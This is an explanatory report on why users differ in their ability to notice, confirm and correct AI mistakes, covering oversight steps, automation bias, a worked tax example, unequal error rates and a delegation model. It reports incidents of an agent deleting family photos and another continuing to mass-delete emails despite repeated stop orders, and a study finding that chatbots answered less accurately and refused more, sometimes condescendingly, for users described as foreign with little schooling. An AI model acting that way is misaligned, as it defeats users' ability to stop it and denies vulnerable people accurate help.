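# Unequal Ability of Users to Notice and Correct AI Mistakes

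## What user oversight asks of a person

User oversight means that the person an AI system is working for checks, stops and corrects it. Examples include a student looking up a reference that a chatbot supplied and a shopper canceling an order that an AI agent placed by mistake. An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as clicking, buying or editing files, as well as answering. Most consumer AI products depend on this checking to some degree. Users differ widely in what they know, which languages they read, how familiar they are with AI and how they get information from a screen, so a mistake that is obvious to one user can be very hard for another to notice.

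### Why products leave the checking to users

AI companies write the duty to check output into their contracts. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) require users to evaluate output for accuracy before using or sharing it. Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), users should not rely on outputs or actions "without independently confirming their accuracy", and they are responsible for the actions that its AI model, Claude, takes at their direction. Loyal Agents, a project that wants AI providers to accept duties of loyalty towards their users, compared the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok as they stood in April 2026. All four left users with the risk of relying on output, and paying for a subscription made no material difference.

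In the product, this duty appears in small interface elements, such as a line under the chat box warning that AI can make mistakes, a request for approval before an action, or an undo button. Work, an agent product from the French company Mistral, stops for approval before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside system, according to Mistral's *Safety and approvals*. OpenAI, in its August 2026 guidance for workplace teams, lists sources, assumptions, calculations and proposed actions as things to check before anyone acts on a result. Each of these four checks requires different knowledge.

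There are decent reasons for this arrangement. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that developers build agents to work flexibly, without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list every sequence of actions in advance and test it. Testing long sequences also costs far more than testing single answers. And some results are wrong only because the user wanted something else. The user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people's standards for a correct result were subjective and changed over time. Developers can't test against such standards beforehand.

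Mitchell and colleagues agree that human oversight is necessary, but they object that it falls almost entirely on users, who have hardly any of the mechanisms they would need to do it well. Under the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, human overseers are expected to watch for anomalies, interpret outputs, stay alert to their own tendency to over-trust the machine, and intervene, override or reverse where necessary. Mitchell and colleagues argue that governance frameworks like this contain little about whether a person can realistically do all that at each decision. Users also have to supervise the product while doing the task they opened it for.

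Approval prompts are also becoming rarer. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of the company's coding tool approved 97% of the permission prompts they saw. Anthropic has since moved to replace per-action approval with an automated check by default in most Claude apps. The check targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. It does not target mistakes such as a wrong number in an otherwise ordinary document, so users still have to find those themselves.

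### The steps of oversight

Words like "review" and "double-check" make oversight sound like a single act. Dealing with an AI mistake in fact takes a person through several steps:

- Access to evidence: the person can get at the output, a record of what the system did, and whatever material they need to judge it.
- Suspicion: something makes them doubt this particular output.
- Confirmation: some form of verification, such as comparing the output with a source, shows that it really is wrong. Without this step a person may raise a false alarm and "correct" something that was right.
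- Knowing the right answer: they can work out what should be there instead.
- Repair: they can change or undo the result before it does harm.
- Reporting: they tell the developer, or someone else able to act, so that the next person does not meet the same error.

People do not always take these steps in order. They can undo an action without knowing the right answer, or report an error they cannot repair. Still, participants in *When Should Users Check?* (2025) mostly followed a similar sequence when an agent made errors. They went through its history from the beginning, found where it went wrong, corrected that point and had the agent redo the rest.

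The list also fits a more abstract account. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets out four conditions for overseeing a system effectively: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power is the ability to influence the system in the ways that matter, which covers repair. Epistemic access, as *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) explains it, means knowing enough about the system, its current state, the possible interventions and their consequences. It covers everything on the list from access to knowing the right answer. Self-control includes keeping one's attention on the task, and fitting intentions include being willing to make the effort. A user who has all the necessary skills can still fall short on these last two because they are tired or want to be finished.

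In documented incidents, people have got stuck at one step while managing the others. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analysed 695 publicly reported failures of chatbots and agents in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*. In one, a user asked an agent to clean up a computer desktop and could not see which files it was removing until a folder holding about 15 years of family photographs had disappeared. That user lacked access to evidence. Staff at the consulting firm Deloitte had access, because they could have looked up every reference in a A$440,000 report for an Australian government department. The report still went out with fabricated references and an invented quotation from a court judgment, which an academic outside the firm identified.

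Even an expert can fail to stop an AI's mistake. A director of AI alignment at Meta, whose field is making AI systems behave as intended, saw an agent begin mass-deleting her Gmail inbox. She repeatedly ordered it to stop from her phone, but it kept going. By the time she reached her computer and ended the process, it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails. Complaints can also fail. Microsoft's Copilot falsely described a German journalist as the perpetrator of crimes he had reported on, and the false output was removed but returned after three days.

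Wang and colleagues counted 152 incidents in which an error went unnoticed before it affected later actions or people. In 60, the failure was visible but left no time to step in. In 42, an attempt to stop the system or hand over to a human did not work, and in 42, nobody could effectively repair the damage. One incident can count under several of these headings. The figures are good evidence that oversight can succeed at one step and fail at another. However, they cover only incidents that reached public databases, so they don't measure how often such failures happen and are weak evidence about which step fails most.

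Each of the five steps from access to repair depends on the ones before it, so the chances of success multiply. Someone who completes each step nine times in ten will correct about 59 errors in 100 (0.9 to the fifth power is 0.59). Someone who never fails at four of the steps but completes the remaining one only one time in five will correct 20. This second person benefits only from help with the step they fail at. A better undo button, for example, does not help someone who cannot open the evidence.

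### Silent errors and automation bias

A silent error is a mistake that leaves no visible sign of failure, so the result looks finished and correct. Users have to suspect it without the warning that a crashed program or a bounced payment would give them. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied silent errors in programming, where wrong code still passes the visible checks, and found that people often missed them while feeling confident. Anthropic concedes in its terms that outputs may be inaccurate even when their detail makes them look accurate. The help page for OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, which the company has since withdrawn, advised users to stop a task immediately if something seemed suspicious, which is sound advice but doesn't protect them from errors that look fine.

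Overreliance means accepting an AI output that is wrong, and it can have several causes. One is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion, or the absence of one, instead of checking the evidence oneself. But a person who checks everything can also accept a wrong output, without any bias, because they lack the knowledge to recognise the error. A reminder to stay alert might help someone who skipped the check, but it will not help someone who made the check and could not interpret what they found.

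The idea of automation bias comes from aviation research in the 1990s. Airlines and regulators had automated more and more of the cockpit to reduce human error, and psychologists working with NASA suspected that the automation was creating a new kind of error. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes two forms. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not flag it. In a commission error, a person follows the aid's wrong instruction without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it.

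Skitka tested both on 80 students, who used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching a set of gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters warned this group that the aid was not completely reliable but the other instruments were. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18, so the events were not hard to see. On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. Students with the aid followed these instructions 3.92 times on average. Only one student never followed them, and 23% followed them every time.

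The students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 81% when it was 94%, so blind faith in the machine is not a good explanation. The group that used the aid also did better overall, responding correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for the group without it. But the aid concentrated the remaining errors in the places where it failed. These were students in a simplified simulation, with a joystick task that demanded constant attention, so the exact rates should not be applied to pilots, let alone to people using chatbots.

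Skitka also separated two explanations for commission errors. People may never look at the other information, or they may look at it and discount it in favour of the machine. Of the steps above, people who never look stop at suspicion, and people who discount what they see fail at confirmation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions too, including medical diagnosis, and notes that its size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and how far people are held accountable.

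### One wrong figure on a tax form

This example and its tax system are invented. Four people each ask an AI agent to complete an income tax return from a folder of documents. Each folder contains an employer's statement showing gross pay of 42,000, a pension contribution of 3,600 and taxable pay of 38,400. The employer has already subtracted the contribution to get the taxable pay. The agent copies the taxable pay correctly, but then enters the 3,600 on the form's line for pension contributions, which deducts it a second time.

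| | Agent's return | Correct return |
|---|---|---|
| Taxable pay | 38,400 | 38,400 |
| Deduction for pension contributions | 3,600 | 0 |
| Income taxed | 34,800 | 38,400 |
| Tax at 20% | 6,960 | 7,680 |

The tax comes out 720 too low, and the person may later owe that sum plus a penalty. Nothing warns them of the error, because the form accepts the entry and the sums add up. Checking the entry against the employer's statement falsely reassures them, because 3,600 is printed there.

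One of the four is an accountant. Another reads the form in a second language. The third is blind and uses a screen reader, software that speaks a screen's contents or shows them in braille, usually one item at a time. The fourth has never filed a tax return.

The accountant and the newcomer can easily get at the evidence by opening the form and the statement side by side. The second-language reader can do the same, but a footnote explaining that the contribution has already been deducted is evidence only to someone who can understand it. For the blind user, access depends almost entirely on the file. If the employer issued the statement as a scanned image without a text layer, the screen reader may have nothing to read aloud. If the document is properly structured, the blind user hears each figure with its label and may well give the pension line more attention than someone skimming the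 page.

The accountant has seen deductions counted twice before and so is more likely to suspect the mistake, though less so on the fortieth return of the day. The newcomer doesn't know what a normal return looks like and has no reason to question a smaller tax bill. The second-language reader might have run a payroll office in another country and be wary of exactly this mistake.

Subtracting 3,600 from 42,000 and seeing that the answer is the taxable pay is enough to confirm the error. Any of the four can do this once they think of it, and it takes very little language. A translation tool could still make the error harder to confirm by using the same term for "gross pay" and "taxable pay". The blind user may have to remember figures from two documents while moving between them.

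The right entry is zero, and the accountant and the payroll manager would enter it without hesitating. The newcomer has correctly sensed that something is wrong, but might delete the 3,600 and then put it back, because the form has a line for pension contributions and leaving it empty looks like a mistake.

Before the return is submitted, a user can correct the mistake by typing one digit, provided the field works with a screen reader. If the agent has already submitted it, all four users need to file an amended return, which has its own instructions in the official language, and the accountant's only remaining advantage is knowing that amended returns exist. The accountant may be the worst at reporting the mistake, fixing the figure in ten seconds and moving on while the agent repeats the error in other people's returns. The newcomer who struggled for an hour has more reason to press the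 feedback button.

A person's ability to notice and correct a mistake depends on the person, the task and the interface together, not on belonging to a group. The accountant could be blind, or could be the one reading in a second language. Changing any of these factors can change how the four rank as checkers. If the agent showed the words "already subtracted from taxable pay" beside its entry, the newcomer might catch the error unaided. If the task were a letter in the second-language reader's mother tongue, that reader could be the best checker of the four. If the agent filed the return without showing it, the accountant would have no more chance of catching the 3,600 than anyone else. Wang and colleagues reached a similar view from their incident records, where what people could know, see, stop and undo depended heavily on how the agent was set up, not only on the underlying model.

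## Unequal error rates and unequal detection

All four people in the tax example received the same mistake and differed only in their chances of catching it. AI systems also make more mistakes for some people than for others, as when a speech recogniser mishears one accent more often than another. These two inequalities are easy to confuse because both can leave the same person worse off. Researchers can measure unequal error rates from the system's outputs alone, but to measure unequal detection they have to watch people check those outputs. Most fairness audits, which test whether a system performs worse for some groups than for others, examine only the outputs.

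### How the two inequalities combine

Let e be the error rate, the share of outputs or actions that are wrong for a given group. Let d be the detection rate, the share of those errors that the user notices, and c the correction rate, the share of noticed errors that the user puts right before they do harm. Users then fix d × c of the errors, and the share of all tasks that end with an uncorrected error is:

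e × (1 − d × c)

Of the steps of oversight, d covers access to evidence, suspicion and confirmation, while c covers knowing the right answer and repair. The rates in this table are invented:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate (e) | 5% | 10% |
| Detection rate (d) | 60% | 30% |
| Correction rate (c) | 90% | 50% |
| Errors fixed per 100 tasks | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| Errors left per 100 tasks | 2.3 | 8.5 |

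Group B encounters twice as many errors as group A but is left with 3.7 times as many uncorrected ones. An audit of the system alone would show only the doubling. The rest of the gap arises because 85% of errors remain uncorrected after checking in group B, compared with 46% in group A.

Removing only one of the inequalities closes a bit more than half of the gap between the two groups. If the developer cut group B's error rate to 5%, its members would still have 4.25 uncorrected errors per 100 tasks, nearly twice as many as group A, even though an audit would show equal error rates. If group B's members could instead check as well as group A and the system stayed the same, 4.6 errors would remain.

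The formula treats every error as equally harmful. It also uses a single average detection rate, d, for errors that range from obvious to nearly invisible, so researchers who measure d on one mix of errors can't safely apply it to another. Finally, it leaves out correct outputs that users wrongly reject, which can make a useless checker look excellent.

### Telling errors apart from correct outputs

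Suppose a distrustful user rejects 90% of outputs, whether right or wrong, and so catches 90% of errors. If the error rate is 10% and the user corrects 90% of the errors they catch, the formula gives 1.9 uncorrected errors per 100 tasks. Someone who checks as well as group A would leave 4.6 at the same error rate.

Out of 100 outputs, 10 are wrong, and the distrustful user rejects 9 of those and 81 of the 90 right ones. One in ten of the rejected outputs is wrong, the same proportion as among all outputs, so the user picks out errors no better than someone who rejects 90% of outputs at random.

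Signal detection theory, a framework that psychologists use to study how people tell signals from noise, deals with this by using two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of wrong outputs that the user flags, so it is the detection rate under another name. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of correct outputs that the user flags. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the difference between them after a transformation:

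d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(10%) is −1.28. The user who distrusts everything has a d′ of 1.28 − 1.28 = 0 and cannot tell mistakes from correct answers.

People with the same sensitivity can behave very differently. A user who catches 60% of errors and flags 10% of correct outputs has a d′ of 1.53. So does a user who catches 90% of errors and flags 40% of correct outputs. The second user objects more readily but is no better at telling errors from correct outputs. A separate measure, response bias, captures this readiness to object. It equals −½ × [z(H) + z(F)], which is 0.51 for the more accepting user and −0.51 for the more suspicious one.

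Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed studying human overseers in terms of sensitivity and response bias, since features of the task, the system and the person can affect the two separately. A warning to be careful, for example, might make people flag more outputs, both correct and incorrect, without making them better at telling which are wrong. Common measures can miss such a change. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) points out that studies usually report accuracy and how often people agree with the AI, and that neither measure shows whether a design has changed how much evidence people require before they decide.

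How suspicious a user should be also depends on the error rate. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which sets out the theory behind a test of AI skills, gives a formula for the best threshold. A user should flag an output when the evidence is at least a certain number of times as likely with a wrong output as with a right one. That number is the ratio of right outputs to wrong ones, multiplied by the ratio of the harm from flagging a right output to the harm from accepting a wrong one. If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 19 at an error rate of 5% and 9 at 10%. Group B should therefore object on weaker evidence than group A, and the same advice about how far to trust the product will suit at most one of them.

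A user's own ability matters too. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models people deciding whether to take an AI's advice, and finds that leaning towards acceptance helps when the AI is more accurate than the person but can hurt when the person is more accurate. So a novice who accepts nearly everything may be making a reasonable choice and still catch very few of the AI's mistakes.

### Chatbots and the people who write to them

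*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tests whether chatbots answer less accurately when they have information about who is asking. The MIT researchers gave 1,817 multiple-choice questions to GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the much smaller Llama 3 8B. The questions came from SciQ, a collection of science exam questions, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. The researchers placed a short biography of the supposed user before each question, varying schooling, English proficiency and country of origin. They compared the answers with those the models gave to the same questions without a biography.

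On TruthfulQA, all three models did significantly worse for users with little schooling and for non-native speakers. The SciQ results were patchier, and GPT-4's slight drops in this comparison were not statistically significant. The largest fall came from Claude, in a test that kept the hobbies and other details in each pair of biographies identical and changed only the schooling:

| Biography | Claude's SciQ answers correct |
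|---|---|
| None | 95.6% |
| Highly educated American | 94.1% |
| Highly educated Iranian | 94.8% |
| American with little schooling | 91.7% |
| Iranian with little schooling | 69.3% |

Describing the user as Iranian or as having little schooling lowered Claude's score by less than four points each, but describing the user as both lowered it by 26. Refusals counted as failures, and across the main experiments Claude declined 10.9% of questions from foreign users with little schooling, compared with 3.6% when it was given no biography. Some of the refusals were condescending or imitated broken English. A refusal is much easier to notice than a wrong answer, but the person who receives one cannot see that the same model answered the same question for someone else.

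MIT News (2026), in *Study: AI chatbots provide less-accurate information to vulnerable users*, reported significant drops across all three models and both sets of questions, which is broader than the paper's results. The study's researchers also had a language model write most of the biographies, and they acknowledge that the caricatures may exaggerate the effect. Llama's SciQ score fell from 88.7% to 67.4% when the biography described a highly educated American, lower than its 74.3% for an American with little schooling. Part of what looks like discrimination may therefore be a small model performing worse whenever irrelevant text precedes the question. All three models are also long out of date. The experiment is good evidence that a description of the user can change accuracy, but it only weakly indicates how large the gap is for real users today.

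The way people write to a chatbot reveals something about them, even when they don't describe themselves. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) took real requests for writing help and had a language model translate the Chinese ones into English at controlled levels of fluency. They gave 5,000 of the resulting prompts to 34 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and had another model rate the responses on a five-point scale.

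A one-point improvement in one aspect of a prompt's fluency, on a four-point scale, was associated with a gain of 0.04 to 0.14 points in response quality. This gain is small; for comparison, a tenfold increase in model size was associated with a gain of about 0.21 points. A weak writer may, however, score low on several aspects at once. The ratings are also noisy, since the judging model's scores correlated at only 0.55 with human raters' scores.

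Some kinds of flaw are harder to detect than others. The models did not copy spelling and grammar mistakes from the prompts, but their responses did mirror weak organisation and limited vocabulary. A spell-checker would find little wrong with such a response, and the person who wrote the prompt may not notice the weakness either.

Dialect can also lower accuracy. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) rewrote test questions in several varieties of English. On questions that models had answered correctly in standard English, accuracy in Singaporean and African American English fell by 7 to 20 percentage points on MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects, and by 5 to 16 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Counting only those questions makes the drops look steeper, because a model can't gain points on them. The average drops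 over all questions were smaller. Several of the models were also small.

Rewritten questions also poorly represent how people talk. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) criticises the field's dependence on text that is synthetic or taken out of context, and uses 100 excerpts from recorded conversations instead. It tests whether models can identify features of the dialect and continue a conversation appropriately, but not how often they give its speakers wrong answers.

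Some audits find no gap. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) gave four recent models 433 engineering questions in both Persian and English. The advantage for English ranged from −0.2 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 2.5 points for Grok 4, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The test could reliably detect only gaps of about five or six points or more, so smaller ones may exist. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that every group of non-English speakers now faces a much higher error rate on every task.

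### Speech recognition

The evidence for unequal error rates is stronger in speech recognition, where researchers can have different people read the same sentences. A 2020 audit found that five commercial systems made roughly twice as many errors for Black speakers as for White speakers. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer open-weight models on about 43,000 recordings. It measured word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words spoken.

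All nine models had their highest error rate for Black speakers, and the difference from White speakers was statistically clear in eight. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had the lowest error rate for Black speakers, but it still got 8.45% of their words wrong, against 2.79% for White speakers, the widest relative gap of any model. Wav2Vec2, an older model, had the narrowest spread across ethnic groups because it performed badly for everyone, with an error rate of 41.6% for Black speakers. Ginjala and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both each group's error rate and the ratio between groups.

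Whisper, a family of speech recognisers from OpenAI, had a different problem with Indian accents. Across 511 recordings, its largest version added 495 words that nobody had said, and its overall error rate for these speakers was higher than the smallest tested version's. Many of the added words came in repetitive loops, which a reader would probably spot. About 9% were inventions that changed the meaning. In one case, Whisper transcribed "grow sea monkeys" as "go and see what happens", a natural phrase that someone without the recording would have no reason to suspect.

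Word error rate gives these two kinds of mistake the same weight. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Cheng, Clemmensen and Das, 2026) showed that measures based on meaning reveal biases, and disagreements between models, that word error rate misses. Tests on clean recordings can also miss biases. When Ginjala and colleagues inserted silence equal to a quarter of each recording's length, the error rate of the smallest Whisper model roughly quadrupled for African accents but barely changed for Canadian ones.

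Commercial products also make more mistakes with some accents than with others. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) tested two commercial systems that listen and reply in speech, one of them OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2. They answered 93.8% and 94.6% of comprehension questions correctly when the voice had a General American accent, and 88.1% and 89.8% when it had a Mandarin accent. Both systems therefore gave wrong answers nearly twice as often to the Mandarin-accented voices.

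### Agents that work through assistive technology

An agent can also be less reliable when it has to work in the way a disabled user does. Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues (2026), in *A11y-CUA Dataset*, recorded eight sighted people and eight blind or low-vision people doing 60 everyday tasks on a Windows computer, such as making a chart or moving a file. The sighted participants completed 99% of the tasks and the blind and low-vision participants about 85%. The researchers then gave the same tasks to agents under three conditions. These are the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5:

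| Condition | Tasks completed | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse, keyboard and full screen | 78.3% | 325 seconds |
| Keyboard only | 41.7% | 651 seconds |
| Screen magnified to 150% | 28.3% | 1,072 seconds |

Qwen3-VL-32B, an open-weight model, completed 20% of the tasks under ordinary conditions and none under the other two. The magnifier result is the least certain of Claude's figures, because the paper's account by type of task mentions only two successes, while 28.3% of 60 tasks would be 17.

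These percentages do not measure the error rates that blind and sighted customers would experience, because the researchers restricted the agent and nobody supervised it. A blind person who hands a whole task to an ordinary agent gets the unrestricted version, which uses a mouse and the full screen. The lower scores matter when the person wants to follow along or take over halfway, because the agent then has to work in a way that the person's own software can track. The keyboard-only condition also only roughly imitates screen reader use, since the agent could still see the entire screen.

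In all three conditions, the agents often made a silent error in which they completed every intermediate step but left out the last one, such as pressing "Save" or "Apply". Blind and low-vision participants had habits that might catch this error. They waited for the screen reader to finish, repeated an action to make sure it had worked, and listened for confirmations such as "Saved". Sighted participants rarely repeated an action to confirm it. Blind and low-vision users might therefore notice this error more often, even though the agent is harder for them to follow. The experiment could not test this, because the participants did the tasks themselves and never checked an agent's work.

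### Whether users notice

None of these audits measured whether users detect errors. Poole-Dayan and colleagues warn that misinformation may reach the people "who are least able to identify it". This is plausible, but their experiment had no human users, so it supports only the part of the claim about error rates.

In *Reviewing Speech Input with Audio* (2020), blind and sighted participants dictated text and then tried to find the recognition errors in it. Blind participants found only about 40% of the errors, which was not significantly different from the sighted participants' result, although the researchers had expected the groups to differ. *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors* (2024) gives the rates as 42% and 38%, and notes that the blind participants had extensive experience with synthetic speech. The blind participants were also more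 worried about errors, but neither the experience nor the worry gave them a clear advantage.

When two groups catch the same share of errors, the group with the higher error rate is still left with more of them. As a rough illustration, suppose that Black and White speakers both catch 40% of the errors that Qwen3-ASR-1.7B makes and fix every one they catch. Black speakers would be left with 5.1 wrong words per 100 and White speakers with 1.7, the same threefold ratio as before. To end up with as few errors as White speakers, Black speakers would have to catch and fix 80% of theirs. A group with a higher error rate has to be better at checking, and spend more effort on it, to reach the same result.

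People may also prevent some errors, which an audit of prepared recordings cannot show. Liang and Wassink (2026), in *This Wasn't Made for Me*, surveyed 215 speakers of underrepresented dialects in four parts of the United States. Many described changing how they spoke, for example by exaggerating their pronunciation or switching to another variety of English. They often recognised that the technology had not been built for them, but still took its failures as a sign of their own inadequacy. People who blame their own speech for an error have noticed it but have little reason to report it.

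Chatbots that remember their users raise a similar difficulty. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) argues that simulated audits can miss harms that arise from how real people use a personalised product. These audits start each conversation from scratch and use a name or dialect to represent a group.

Measuring detection properly would mean giving members of different groups the same mixture of right and wrong outputs and recording both hits and false alarms, because scoring hits alone would favour people who distrust everything. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes a test close to this design, although it is meant to assess individuals, not compare groups. Candidates check an AI's draft that contains planted errors. To pass, they have to catch the errors and leave correct content alone, including true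 statements that look surprising.

At first, the designers asked the AI itself to slip a false claim about the candidate's documents into its draft. It would not do this, and when it gave its reasons, candidates could see that someone had tried to plant an error. The designers now use code to insert the errors after the model has replied.

### Audits run by users

Belonging to a group can also help a person notice faults that an outsider may miss, such as a mistake in a picture of one of the group's ceremonies. In a user-led audit, the people a system affects choose what to test, collect its outputs and judge them. *Investigating Youth AI Auditing* (2025) cites earlier studies in which ordinary users discovered harmful biases in image generators that expert auditors had failed to detect. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), a paper on designing audit tools with teachers in Hawai'i, cites similar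 evidence that communities find culturally specific harms that standard evaluations miss.

*ModelCitizens* (2025) compared insiders and outsiders more directly, by having both members of a group and people outside it rate how toxic texts about that group were. Outsiders rated content about Asian people as less toxic than Asian raters did, but they rated content about Black people, women and LGBTQ+ people as more toxic than members of those groups did. If the group's own judgement is the standard, outsiders missed harm in the first case and raised false alarms in the others, so making outside reviewers more suspicious would have reduced one problem and worsened the other.

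Members of a group do not all agree on what is unfair. Langer and colleagues note that measuring how well people detect unfairness requires first choosing a standard of fairness. Unfairness can't be checked against a correct answer the way a misheard word can. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) adds that participants in earlier studies often disagreed and sometimes reasoned from folk theories about how the technology works. Their reports are good leads, but someone still has to test whether the patterns they describe hold across many outputs.

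Tools can help users find AI mistakes. *WeAudit* (2025) is a system that guides users as they audit generative AI with the people who build it. *MonitrLLM* (2026) is a platform for community-led evaluation of language models. It draws on earlier work in which people without technical training led large investigations once they had help forming hypotheses, collecting evidence and presenting it.

Such audits work partly because they compare many outputs. Someone who asks an image generator for one picture of a doctor and gets a man has no reason to call that picture an error. A group that collects 200 such pictures can see whether nearly all of them show men. Even a skilled user cannot see this kind of fault by checking only their own results. Public audits have also led companies to fix their products. For example, makers of face analysis software improved it after a published audit showed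 disparities between groups. Such a fix lowers the error rate for everyone in the affected group, including people who would never have noticed the mistakes.

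## How people decide whether to check

How many errors users notice depends partly on how carefully they check, which takes time. In a survey reported in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 94.7% of respondents said they verified chatbot answers sometimes but not always, and only 14 people said they always did. Participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues decided how much to check based on the stakes, the time they had, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI.

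If people weigh the time and effort of checking against its benefit, those who are bad at spotting errors have less reason to check. Less skilled users may therefore also put less effort into checking.

### A model of delegating and checking

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, turn this idea into a mathematical model. A worker has one task and can do it by hand or give it to an AI. A worker who delegates also chooses how hard to check the result, and redoes the task by hand after noticing an error. The model uses these symbols:

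- d is delegation, the probability that the worker gives the task to the AI. It is not the detection rate, which is what d means in the formula e × (1 − d × c).
- s is the effort the worker puts into checking, from 0 to 1.
- φ(s) is the detection function, the chance of noticing an AI error at effort s. This is the detection rate. It is zero without effort, and each further bit of effort adds less than the one before.
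- α is verification reliability. The higher it is, the more errors a given effort uncovers.
- β is execution efficiency. The higher it is, the less it costs the worker to do the task by hand.
- p_w and p_a are the chances that the worker alone and the AI alone get the task right.

The chance that the task ends up right is:

p(d, s) = (1 − d)p_w + d·p_a + d(1 − p_a)φ(s)p_w

The three terms cover tasks the worker does by hand, tasks the AI gets right, and tasks the AI gets wrong but the worker notices and redoes successfully. A worker who always delegates fails with probability (1 − p_a)(1 − φ(s)p_w). This equals e × (1 − d × c), where the detection rate d is φ(s) and the correction rate c is p_w.

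The worker gains b_W from a success and loses l_W from a failure. Doing the task by hand costs C_w, and checking costs C_v(s). The net benefit of checking, which Huang and colleagues call the verification surplus, is:

Φ(s) = (1 − p_a) × [(b_W + l_W)p_w − C_w] × φ(s) − C_v(s)

The bracketed term is the value of noticing one error. Redoing the task turns a failure into a success with probability p_w, but the worker has to do the work. The worker chooses the effort s that maximizes Φ(s), and doesn't check if Φ(s) is never positive. Because the worker's payoff is linear in d, the extent of delegation, the best choice is nearly always to delegate completely or not at all. That leaves manual work, delegation without checking, and delegation with checking.

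### Equal workers, unequal results

In the paper's main example, the AI is right 65% of the time and the worker 75%. A success adds 8 to the payoff and a failure subtracts 6. Using the AI subtracts nothing, checking subtracts s, and manual work subtracts 5(1 − β). The detection function is φ(s) = 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs). Huang and colleagues chose these values to make the model's effects visible and did not estimate them from real workplaces.

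At β = 0.5, manual work reduces the payoff by 2.5, so its expected payoff is 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 − 2.5 = 2.0. The expected payoff of delegating without checking is 0.65 × 8 − 0.35 × 6 = 3.1, so every worker with this β delegates.

Whether they also check depends on α. Noticing an error is worth 14 × 0.75 − 2.5 = 8, and the AI makes an error 35% of the time, so the surplus is 2.8φ(s) − s. The first bit of effort raises φ by 2α per unit and so returns 5.6α for every unit it costs. Checking therefore pays only if α is above 1/5.6, or about 0.18. Above that point, the best effort is √(1.4/α) − 1/(2α). (The paper prints a slightly different formula for the effort, but its definitions lead to this one.)

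| Verification reliability (α) | Checking effort (s) | AI errors noticed (φ) | Tasks right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0% | 65% |
| 0.2 | 0.15 | 6% | 66% |
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 23% | 71% |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 40% | 76% |
| 1.0 | 0.68 | 58% | 80% |

Without the AI, all five workers would get 75% of tasks right. With it, the best checker gains five percentage points and the worst loses ten. AI access raises the success rate only for workers whose α is above about 0.47. The last two workers put in almost the same effort, yet one notices 40% of the errors and the other 58%, so requiring everyone to spend the same time checking would not equalise their results.

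At β = 0.8, the burden of manual work is only 1 and its return is 3.5, compared with 3.1 for unchecked delegation, so workers with low checking skill (α) do the task themselves. At α ≈ 0.35, workers switch abruptly from delegating nothing to delegating everything, with a checking effort of about 0.75. They then notice about 35% of the AI's errors and succeed 74% of the time, slightly less often than by hand. The small improvement in checking skill makes the results slightly worse because it is just enough to make delegation attractive.

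### Why this needs no bias or laziness

The worker with α = 0.1 knows all the odds and dislikes effort no more than the others do. For this worker, checking as hard as possible would uncover only 17% of the AI's errors. Catching those errors would add 0.47 to the worker's payoff, but the effort would subtract 1. Delegating without checking raises the payoff from 2.0 to 3.1, even though more tasks go wrong.

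The loss falls on whoever depends on the work. In the example, the employer has more at stake than the worker and bears only part of the burden of effort. Before the AI is introduced, every worker with β = 0.5 is worth 6.75 to the employer. Afterwards, the worker with α = 0.1 is worth 4.9 and the worker with α = 1 about 8.5. For a consumer who bears all the consequences of an error, accepting more mistakes in exchange for less work may be a good deal, so a low detection rate alone does not show that the user is worse off.

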